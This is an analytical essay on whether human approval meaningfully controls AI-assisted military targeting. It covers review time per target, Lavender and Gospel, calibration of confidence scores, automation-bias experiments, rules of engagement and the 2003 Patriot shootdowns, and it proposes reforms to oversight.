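In a real operation, the corps's targeting team processed far fewer targets, 55 a day, according to *Defense Command and Control* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO also reported that officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. With the 20 reviewers from the example, the time available for each target would fall from more than four hours to less than three minutes.

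Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that Maven can already process 5,000 targets a day, up from around 1,000 before it included language models. She adds that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Processing a target may involve far less than approving a strike on it, so the 5,000 is better read as the number of items that could reach reviewers than as the number of attacks.

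Figures from the 2026 war with Iran, such as the 1,000 targets on the first day, count attacks. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer later stated under oath that Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets over 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict". That averages 425 a day for both countries together, well below the first day's 1,000. Just Security, which collected the Pentagon and Airwars figures, cautions that they do not prove AI made the pace possible, though American commanders say AI helps them act faster.

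### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of hurried approvals comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Another system, Lavender, by most accounts rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers on condition of anonymity.

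The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output early in the war, found about 90 percent of it correct, and then let staff adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

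The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the approval logs. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review the reporting on both systems and warn that it is hard to establish what a system did in a particular strike without privileged access. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure skips it, and a database that scores people can also work as a recommendation system, even if the army doesn't call it one.

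If the officers' figures are right, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 17 shifts of 12 hours, and around 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking whether the target is male would catch almost none of those errors, because a civilian man who shares a militant's name would pass, so c in the formula would be close to zero. An army could report that a person had approved every strike even though the approvals had protected hardly anyone.

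The Gospel raises the same difficulty with buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system generated 100 a day in the 2021 war.

### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon. One of the five, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had already identified "scale" as the new feature of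 the war in Iran, particularly in targeting with Maven, in the CFR panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

The testimony is informed criticism from outside the military, and it does not supply the missing error rates. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* sets out the defense of current practice: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target, and commanders make the final decision. US Army doctrine also makes the commander the final authority on how much risk to accept. But a headquarters could follow all of these steps while spending ten seconds on each, so the defense does not address the witnesses' question of whether people have enough time to carry them out.

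Retired generals quoted by Task & Purpose also support the use of AI in targeting. Joseph Votel, who once led US Central Command, favours it for selecting targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes between AI that supports the decision to strike and AI that controls it. The distinction is reasonable, but a headquarters can move from the first to the second without changing its software, by giving officers less time to review each recommendation. An officer with an hour can examine a recommendation before deciding, but if the officer has only 20 seconds, the AI more or less makes the decision.

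### Targets reviewed years before the war

Counting only the review time available on the day of the strike can exaggerate the problem. Armed forces keep lists of targets for possible wars, and staff may have reviewed an air base or a radar station over months or years. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets in the example went through vetting and validation in peacetime and need only five minutes each to confirm. The 20 reviewers would then have an average of 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This argument is convincing for large fixed sites whose purpose is obvious, and some of the targets struck on the first day in Iran were probably such sites.

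Vetting targets in advance works less well for a building whose use can change. In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to monitor listed targets continually, but to vet one again only if someone had observed a significant change in its function. Commands were supposed to review the target lists in existing war plans at least every three years. The recommended interval for reviewing the exact points at which weapons aim was five years.

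Suppose a furniture dealer takes over the warehouse a year after the last review. If nobody notices, the change could go unrecorded for two years, until the next scheduled review of the list, unless the command has set a shorter limit on the age of its intelligence. Meanwhile, the target's long history on the list makes its file look more reliable than it is. Marijan notes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, based on later reporting, that outdated intelligence was also the likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab.

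The five minutes on the day of the strike are therefore for finding out whether anything has changed since the last review. A reviewer with a recent photograph could often do this in that time. Software that compares old and new images would help, and would probably improve accuracy more than software that proposes further targets.

Peacetime review does not help with dynamic targets, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road, because they have no file built up over years. These targets are likely to make up a growing share of the work as a war goes on, because a force uses up its list of fixed sites and has to find new targets. Peacetime review also cannot cover targets that software has only just generated, even if they are buildings. If the Gospel produced 100 new targets a day, as Kochavi said, nobody can have spent years reviewing them.

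### Limiting the number of targets per reviewer

A cap on targets per reviewer would guarantee each recommendation a minimum amount of attention. The 2016 limit of about 20 targets per vetting session was a cap that commands could exceed if they gave a reason. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes that legal reviews set realistic minimum times for human assessment. With a minimum of 30 minutes per target, the 20 reviewers in the example could assess 480 targets a day. The commander would have to postpone the other 520 or find more reviewers.

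If the staffing claims are true, an army should be able to find more reviewers. One that now needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 could return 80 of the people it freed to checking. It would then have 100 reviewers, enough to spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

Just Security compared the military AI bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 and found that none dealt with the consequences of pace and scale. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. A force could meet this accuracy standard and still make ten times as many mistakes as before by using the weapons on ten times as many targets.

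In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, given the pace and scale of the fighting. A rigid cap would be dangerous if it made a crew wait 30 minutes while an enemy launcher prepared to fire. But the cap could apply in full to targets that can wait, such as a warehouse, and a commander could exceed it for urgent targets by recording the reason, much as the 2016 rules required for expedited vetting.

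A minimum review time also doesn't ensure that anyone looks carefully. Airports deal with a similar weakness by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures and recording how many they spot. A headquarters could similarly put known errors into its queue, as long as it removed them before any strike. It could then measure c and see at what pace it starts to fall. Reviewers also need to be able to act on their doubts. Marijan asks for them to have authority and institutional support as well as time, so that they can reject a recommendation without suffering for it.

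### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors, a quarter of the errors get through. In the example, wrong strikes would fall from five to two or three. But if the two reviewers have to share the same 14,400 minutes, each has half as long. If that lowered each reviewer's catch rate from 50 to 30 percent, 4.9 of the ten errors would get through, almost as many as the five that one reviewer with all the time would miss.

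It makes more sense to require a second reviewer only where the expected harm to civilians passes a threshold. If 100 of the 1,000 targets qualified, the staff would have 1,100 reviews and could spend 13.1 minutes on each. Each of the other 900 targets would lose little more than a minute of review time.

This remedy can fail because the file determines whether a target reaches the threshold. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the estimate of civilian harm will leave out the children, and the target may never reach the second reviewer. A sensible rule would also send a target for a second review if its intelligence is old, an agency has disagreed, or a vote is missing.

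The two reviewers must also rely on different evidence. If both look at the same label on the same screen, they are likely to make the same mistake. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This requirement is useful, but the second source must also be independent of whatever the model used. An old database entry, for example, is a non-AI source, but the model may have taken its label from that entry.

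### Separating finders from authorisers

The 2016 procedure already kept some of these jobs separate. The agencies that vetted a target left its validation to the command and could not alter the target's file during a vetting session. Maven puts much of that process on one screen. In a cell of 20, the officer who confirmed the yellow box around the warehouse may sit next to the officer who approves the attack, or may be the same person.

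An army could probably also set Maven to stop anyone from approving a target they had nominated, since the software can restrict data and change its display according to a user's role, as Probasco describes. This would take hardly any reviewer time. It would also help with incentives, because a team judged by how efficiently it produces targets has a reason to let doubtful ones through. The officer who approves strikes should report to someone who does not judge performance by the number approved.

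Separation does not reduce the number of recommendations, so an independent officer may still have only 20 seconds to review each one. It is also hard to maintain in dynamic targeting, where the crew that finds a launcher may have to decide within minutes whether to attack it. These targets have had the least review beforehand.

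## Approving a recommendation whose basis cannot be inspected

The claim that accountability rules carry over assumes that the person deciding can know what a recommendation is based on. An analyst can answer questions about a recommendation, but a program may provide only a label and a score. An officer may be unable to find out why the software proposed a target, even with a whole morning to spend on it.

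### The reasonable commander

The law of war judges commanders by what a reasonable person would have decided with the information available at the time, a test known as the reasonable commander standard. An early case concerned Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, though they never did. As Trabucco and Larsen (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a Nuremberg tribunal held that the destruction was not criminal because Rendulic had acted on his judgement of the information he had.

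In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. This standard excuses honest mistakes but doesn't protect a commander who avoids asking questions. An officer who hears that the warehouse is in "an old database entry" and doesn't ask how old has probably not made reasonable use of the information.

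The standard works well when a commander's questions can be answered. According to Trabucco and Larsen, a commander using opaque software can't learn how it reached a conclusion or confirm that it worked as intended. They argue that a commander has a duty to disregard a system that consistently makes errors, but a commander can follow that rule only if someone has counted the errors. They recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

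Armed forces have not settled how much a commander has to find out about an AI recommendation before approving it. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's main doctrines on targeting and the law of war leave open what standard applies to a soldier who acts on such a recommendation.

### What a confidence score of 0.94 means

*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes a targeting system that shows analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. Suppose the warehouse is listed as "missile storage, 0.94". The 0.94 often doesn't mean there is a 94 percent chance that the building holds missiles, although it is natural to read it that way.

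A confidence score is a number that a model computes from its input. Developers can calibrate the scores by comparing them with known cases and adjusting them until about 94 percent of the buildings that score 0.94 are missile stores. If nobody has done this, a score of 0.94 may mean only that the model ranks that building above one that scores 0.80. Even a calibrated score is valid only for a mix of buildings similar to the mix the developers used.

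Suppose the program recognises 94 percent of missile stores and wrongly flags 6 percent of ordinary warehouses. The developers tested it on a collection of buildings, half of which were missile stores. The officer uses it in a city where only one warehouse in a hundred is a missile store.

| | Test collection | City |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missile stores among them | 5,000 | 100 |
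| Missile stores flagged | 4,700 | 94 |
| Ordinary warehouses flagged | 300 | 594 |
| Share of flagged buildings that are missile stores | 94% | 14% |

The program tells missile stores from ordinary warehouses equally well in both places. But the city has so many ordinary warehouses that the 6 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the real missile stores, and about six in seven flagged buildings hold no missiles.

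The same correction works for a single calibrated score, using odds:

odds in the city = odds from the score × (odds of a missile store in the city ÷ odds in the test collection)

A score of 0.94 means odds of 0.94 to 0.06, or about 15.7 to 1. The odds in the test collection were 1 to 1, and in the city they are 1 to 99. Dividing 15.7 by 99 gives odds of about 0.16 to 1, which is a probability of about 14 percent. This assumes that missile stores and ordinary warehouses look the same in the city as they did in the tests. If the enemy disguises its stores, or snow covers the roofs, the true figure could be lower.

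If a second, equally accurate and fully independent source also indicates missiles, the probability rises from 14 to about 71 percent.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that they trusted AI more when it was more precise. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. But the program in the example is 94 percent accurate both in the test collection and in the city, so an officer who asks only about its accuracy will not learn that most of its flags in the city are wrong.

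Commanders may also set the score at which a target becomes eligible for attack. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that reports of Israeli staff approving Lavender's targets within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later journalism, they think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the individual approvals. A commander who lowers the threshold from 0.94 to 0.80 accepts more mistaken strikes, but can't estimate how many more without knowing how common real targets are.

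### Four things an officer may not know

An officer may lack four different kinds of knowledge about a recommendation. People often call all of these gaps the "black box" problem, but the remedy for one often does little for the others.

The model's reasoning is the hardest to recover. An image-recognition model can have billions of adjustable numbers, and no one can easily tell which ones turned a picture of crates into the label "missile storage". Language models can write out their reasoning, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armed forces to keep those records. They also suggest requiring that the records be faithful and that suppliers declare any limits to what they can interpret. This is sensible because a plausible written explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

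The age and origin of the data are much easier to show. Someone added the warehouse to a database on a particular day, based on a particular report, and the software could display that date and report next to the score.

The error rate has to come from testing. An officer could reasonably rely on a model that nobody can explain if testers had measured its errors in similar cities and found few. A full account of the model's reasoning about one warehouse wouldn't show how often such reasoning fails. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows how much models can differ in how often they choose civilian targets. In 90 simulated crises with three language models that newer ones have since overtaken, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These simulations don't give an error rate for any system in service, but a buyer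 could run the same comparison on current models.

The officer may also not know what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. When software filters the options first, the commander may never see the alternatives. Software can also filter evidence this way. If a program selects five of 300 images of a warehouse, and one of the other 295 shows a furniture van at the loading dock, the officer has no reason to ask about the van. Explaining the five selected images wouldn't reveal what was left out, so someone has to look through a sample of the images the software discarded.

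Much of the public argument is about reasoning, but for the furniture warehouse a date on the screen might have been enough.

### Do officers defer to the machine?

Opacity does more harm when officers accept doubtful recommendations than when they slow down to question them. Many critics expect officers to accept them because of automation bias. In 2024, Holbrook and colleagues warned about people trusting AI too much in decisions to kill. The same year, Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

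Kahn and colleagues repeated that experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

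On the easier images, where a careful viewer could find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference to them.

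The study also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", an unwarranted distrust of software, in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people who were already right.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. The team built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence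 officers, and that the team found no automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence about whether they would catch a mistake, because a lower approval rate doesn't show that the rejected strikes were the wrong ones. Someone who distrusts all software equally will reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

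In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues measured the mistakes trainee officers made when deciding whether to fire a simulated gun. The trainees watched short films of a person approaching soldiers with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some films carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 trainees who saw clear films, or on another 27 who saw darker, blurred ones. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error.

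With samples this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could also look at the object for themselves, usually for long enough to make up their minds, and the West Point cadets could see the aircraft. An officer can't see what is under a warehouse roof. Deference is most worrying when the user has no other evidence, and neither experiment tested that.

In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The Australian trainees in the laboratory saw deliberate mistakes within minutes, whereas an officer might see 200 correct labels before the first wrong one.

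Officers also face career pressure to approve recommendations. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that commanders who overrule the software and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow it can say they used the most advanced tool available. An officer might therefore approve a strike despite privately doubting the recommendation. Better training in how models work would not remove that incentive.

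Officers can also err by ignoring a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they disregarded their ship's data on the Iranian airliner. Training officers only to resist software might prevent some mistaken strikes on furniture warehouses but cause more mistakes like the one on the Vincennes.

### Proportionality and what software can count

Even if the warehouse does hold missiles, the commander still has to judge whether the strike would be proportionate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so no calculation can settle this. Some legal scholars argue that software nevertheless pushes the judgement towards whatever it can count.

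A program can estimate how many people will be within the blast radius at noon. It is less likely to include a clinic losing its electricity or families leaving the district for good. If the screen shows only the estimate of deaths, the commander may start from that number and adjust it too little for the other harms, which psychologists call anchoring.

Armed forces had this problem long before AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States scored villages on government control and enemy presence, but the scores rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. The United States later used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. The values were meant only to determine who made the decision, but critics feared that commanders would treat them as an allowance for civilian deaths. The Pentagon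 had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

AI produces such numbers faster and in greater quantity. In the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target prepares to move, the analyst requests new options, and the system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of civilian harm. The estimate is useful, but the number alone doesn't show what it covers or what the building holds. Suppose the screen shows three deaths for the warehouse. If the estimate covers only the bomb's own blast, it will be too low if the missiles explode as well. If the building holds furniture, the strike has no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

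Numbers also have advantages. After the strike, investigators can compare an estimate of three deaths with the number of people who died, and if estimates are repeatedly too low, someone can correct the method. Nobody can check or correct a general's unrecorded sense of what was proportionate in this way.

One proposed reform would rely more on numbers. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany fear that software will find so many lawful targets that an army could cause enormous destruction without any single strike breaking the law. Their suggestions include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold, and allowing strikes above that threshold only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that the rule must not encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

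A fixed ceiling would restrain a commander even when the claimed advantage was large, so the objection to an estimate that replaces judgement without anyone noticing doesn't apply to it. That objection is to what the estimate omits. Software could list the omissions beside the number, and the commander could record how they affected the decision.

### Informants, allies and other sources nobody can inspect

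Commanders have always acted on information they could not trace. A handler passes on an informant's report that lorries bring missiles to a warehouse at night, but won't name the informant. An allied agency shares the same conclusion but withholds the intercepted call behind it. Even an analyst who answers every question may not know what first made the warehouse look suspicious. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) considers the demand for explainable AI alongside the limits of human deliberation.

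Trabucco and Larsen consider a similar reply, that decision-support software provides information by analyzing data, much as human analysts do. The reply succeeds on one narrow point. If a reasonable commander may rely on an unnamed informant, it is hard to see why the law would forbid relying on a model merely because no one can follow its reasoning.

Many Western armed forces grade each intelligence report with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, rates the source's reliability, largely on its past record. The number, from 1 to 6, rates the information, partly by whether other sources support it. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. F and 6 mean there isn't enough basis to judge. A new informant normally starts at F, however confident they sound.

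A confidence score resembles the informant's own claim to be 94 percent sure, which a handler would note but not use as the reliability grade. By the same logic, a model that nobody has tested in this city should start at F, even if it did well elsewhere.

A model is in some respects easier to grade than an informant. Testers can show it thousands of buildings whose contents they know, and they can repeat a test after changing one detail. But overrating a model is more dangerous, because its mistakes affect many more targets.

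### What it would take to grade a model

A useful grade would apply to one version of a model, doing one task in one kind of place. A grade of "reliable at finding tanks in open desert" is almost no evidence of how well the model finds warehouses in a port. The grade would need separate figures for missed targets and false alarms, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. It would also need an estimate of how common real targets are where the force intends to use the model.

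The tests would have to be large. For 94 percent of the buildings flagged in the example city to be missile stores, the program could wrongly flag only about 0.06 percent of ordinary warehouses, instead of 6 percent. Testers would have to run it on nearly 5,000 ordinary warehouses with no false alarms to show with 95 percent confidence that it met that standard. A force that can't find that many warehouses could still use the program to suggest where to look, but it shouldn't treat a flag as strong evidence.

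Besides laboratory tests, a model needs a record from actual use. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that military units appoint officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. This would give a model something like an informant's track record. But if the record covered only the buildings that the force struck, nobody would learn how many rejected recommendations had been right or how many missile stores the model had missed. Staff would also have to follow up a random sample of rejected recommendations and of buildings the model had not flagged, and record "unknown" where a bombed building left no evidence of its contents.

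Perry's *Trust but Verify* proposes grading language models for military decision support on character, competence and control, with a weight for each. A weighted total could help a buyer choose between products, but an officer deciding on a strike needs the separate scores, because a high score for character can raise the total of a model that is poor at recognising warehouses.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. The West Point results give some reason to think that officers would use the grades, since the cadets paid attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested.

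### Explanations and recording a judgement first

Armed forces could also change what officers see and when. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion to software and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between approvals based on human intelligence and those based on software.

Explanations may not improve officers' decisions. An explanation helps if officers approve more correct recommendations and reject more wrong ones, but if they approve more of both, it has only made the software more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that people resist automation bias best when the design makes them engage critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little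 about AI. In the warehouse case, "crates and lorries detected" may only reassure the officer, while "last confirmed in February; no later source" gives the officer something to check.

Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's. An analyst would study the photographs, write "probably commercial", and only then see the model's output, "missile storage, 0.94". With both judgements on record, the unit could later count how often analysts changed their minds and check whether they were right to. The record would also make it harder for an analyst to claim afterwards that they had agreed with the software all along.

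We don't yet know whether recording an answer first reduces deference. Everyone in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues answered before receiving advice, so there was no comparison group. Doing so might also make people stubborn. The Australian trainees remained very confident even when they were wrong, and might have become even more confident after writing their answer down. An armed force could test this on old cases whose answers it knows, by giving half its analysts the model's label at the start and the other half only after they had recorded a judgement. The test should include some cases that can't be settled from the photographs alone, because those give analysts the most reason to rely on the label.

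## Rules of engagement when a system makes part of the choice

An analyst who has written down an honest view of the warehouse still cannot order the strike; rules of engagement determine who can. The claim that accountability rules carry over to AI-assisted decisions depends on a person with that authority making the choice within set limits. But software can make much of the choice even when an officer formally issues the order.

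### How the rules work

Most rules of engagement are secret, but the unclassified part of the American standing rules, which date from 2005, contains the usual elements. If the government has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members once they have identified them. They generally may not attack anyone else until that person commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on American forces or on others they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and under the American rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch, and a soldier has to judge which from what else the patrol knows about the road.

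Troops also need positive identification. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined this as "reasonable certainty" that they were aiming at a legitimate military target, and anyone who lacked it had to ask the next higher commander. The card didn't set a percentage for reasonable certainty. A sentry facing a possible car bomb and a staff with a week to study a warehouse probably shouldn't need the same degree of certainty.

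The rules also divide authority by rank. A platoon leader might be free to return rifle fire but need a battalion commander's approval for artillery near houses, and a general's for a strike on a bridge. Self-defence is an exception. American unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, so a lieutenant who sees hostile intent can respond without asking for approval. The most junior person, with the least time to decide, can therefore make the gravest decision. Such decisions are common in air defence, which armed forces automated earliest.

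Rules of engagement apply in law to autonomous weapons. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the Pentagon requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to follow the applicable rules of engagement. The rules are difficult to apply when a system makes part of the choice, because they were written for people who could interpret them.

### What a machine would need to recognise hostile intent

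Suppose soldiers are guarding a road near the warehouse under the rule "engage on hostile intent", and a lorry drives towards them at 60 kilometres an hour. When it is 150 metres away, they have nine seconds before it reaches them.

A machine in the soldiers' place could measure the lorry's speed and distance better than they can. It would then have to estimate whether the lorry could do harm, which depends on a load hidden under a tarpaulin. The hardest part is working out why the driver isn't slowing down. The driver may be a bomber, may have missed the warning sign, or may be taking a wounded child to hospital. A soldier who heard shooting up the road a minute ago has a reason to think the driver is fleeing. The machine can take the shooting into account only if it receives the sound and its developers trained it on how people drive after a shooting.

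Under the American rules, troops should give a warning if time and circumstances permit, and use no more force than the threat requires. The system would therefore also have to account for alternatives such as the barrier, shooting the tyres, or the wall the soldiers could step behind. It would need the current orders, including any change the commander made an hour ago, and would have to hold fire if the lorry braked at 40 metres.

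Developers can avoid most of this by writing a simpler rule that treats a vehicle as hostile if it exceeds 50 kilometres an hour within 100 metres of the post after a warning light. A machine could apply that almost perfectly, but the new rule replaces the driver's intent with the vehicle's speed as the test. An ambulance driver in a hurry would be killed under this rule, even though soldiers who judged well under the original would have held their fire.

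Soldiers use such shortcuts too, and their judgement can be poor. In March 2005, American troops at a temporary roadblock near Baghdad airport shot at a car and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. The soldiers had chosen one line on the road where they would shine a light at approaching cars and another where they would fire warning shots. American investigators estimated the car's speed at about 80 kilometres an hour and found that the soldiers had followed their rules. Italian investigators estimated it at little more than half that and criticised the lack of signs. Sensor data would have resolved the disagreement about speed, but would not have shown whether the driver understood the light.

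Using machines could allow a stricter rule in one respect. Soldiers may act on incomplete evidence because waiting could get them killed. Most of that justification disappears if the lorry is approaching an uncrewed sensor post. A government could then require the post's gun to wait for a hostile act, and accept the loss of some equipment. A machine can also detect incoming fire far more easily than a driver's purpose.

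### Filters, thresholds and vetoes

A commander can delegate part of this decision to a computer without ordering it to decide. This may occur through what the software shows an officer, a number someone set beforehand, or what happens if the officer does nothing.

An officer may be watching a road with 40 vehicles on it while the software displays only the three it rates as threats. The officer has the authority to decide whether to fire on any of the three, but whoever configured the filter decided, perhaps weeks earlier, that the officer would not see the other 37. That person may be a contractor with no authority under the rules of engagement. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work together at different paces, the technology may start to drive human decisions, even with tight guardrails. A filter is much less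 troubling if a commander who could have authorised the engagements approved what it hides, and if the officer can choose to see everything.

A threshold works differently. If a commander approves the 50-kilometre rule on Monday and a machine applies it to a lorry on Friday, the commander exercised the authority on Monday, over every vehicle that would later meet the rule. This may even be better than leaving the decision to a frightened sentry, since the commander had time to think and a lawyer to consult. But if a dam bursts on Thursday night and everyone in the valley is driving fast on Friday, the commander's decision still stands, even though nobody took the flood into account.

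Commanders also can't hand over authority they don't have. If the rules reserve any strike near a hospital for a general, a captain's threshold cannot cover one, so the software needs data on where hospitals are and must stop and refer these cases up the chain of command. The threshold should also expire, just as target intelligence has age limits. Someone has to check how the threshold performs, but that may not happen. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

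When a person holds only a veto, the system proceeds unless that person stops it. Whoever switches on this mode exercises the authority to attack when they switch it on. The person monitoring the system exercises that authority again only if they have enough time to understand the engagement and a working stop button. If six engagements come up together, each with a 12-second window, the person monitoring them has an average of two seconds for each.

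Approval and veto differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. An attack that needs approval won't go ahead if the officer is distracted, confused or cut off by jamming, but an attack the officer can only veto will. Relying on a veto also leaves a poor record, because an investigator who finds no veto in the log can't tell whether the officer agreed, was looking at another screen or never saw the target.

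### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, one after the crew approved the launch and the other while the battery was in automatic mode. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. A few soldiers in a cabin watch the results as symbols on a screen, and a battalion headquarters supervises several batteries.

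On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would threaten the battery itself. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

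A British board of inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several reasons why a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers saw little of the wider air picture. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types that exist worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the much smaller threat from Iraq. It also judged that the rules of engagement for such missiles were not robust enough to prevent the mistake.

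The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The board believed that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

A person with authority approved this launch and acted within the rules. But the software had already classified the target as a missile, so the crew were deciding whether to defend themselves against one. Whoever set the criteria for classifying missiles had made that part of the choice long before the war, without a particular enemy in mind.

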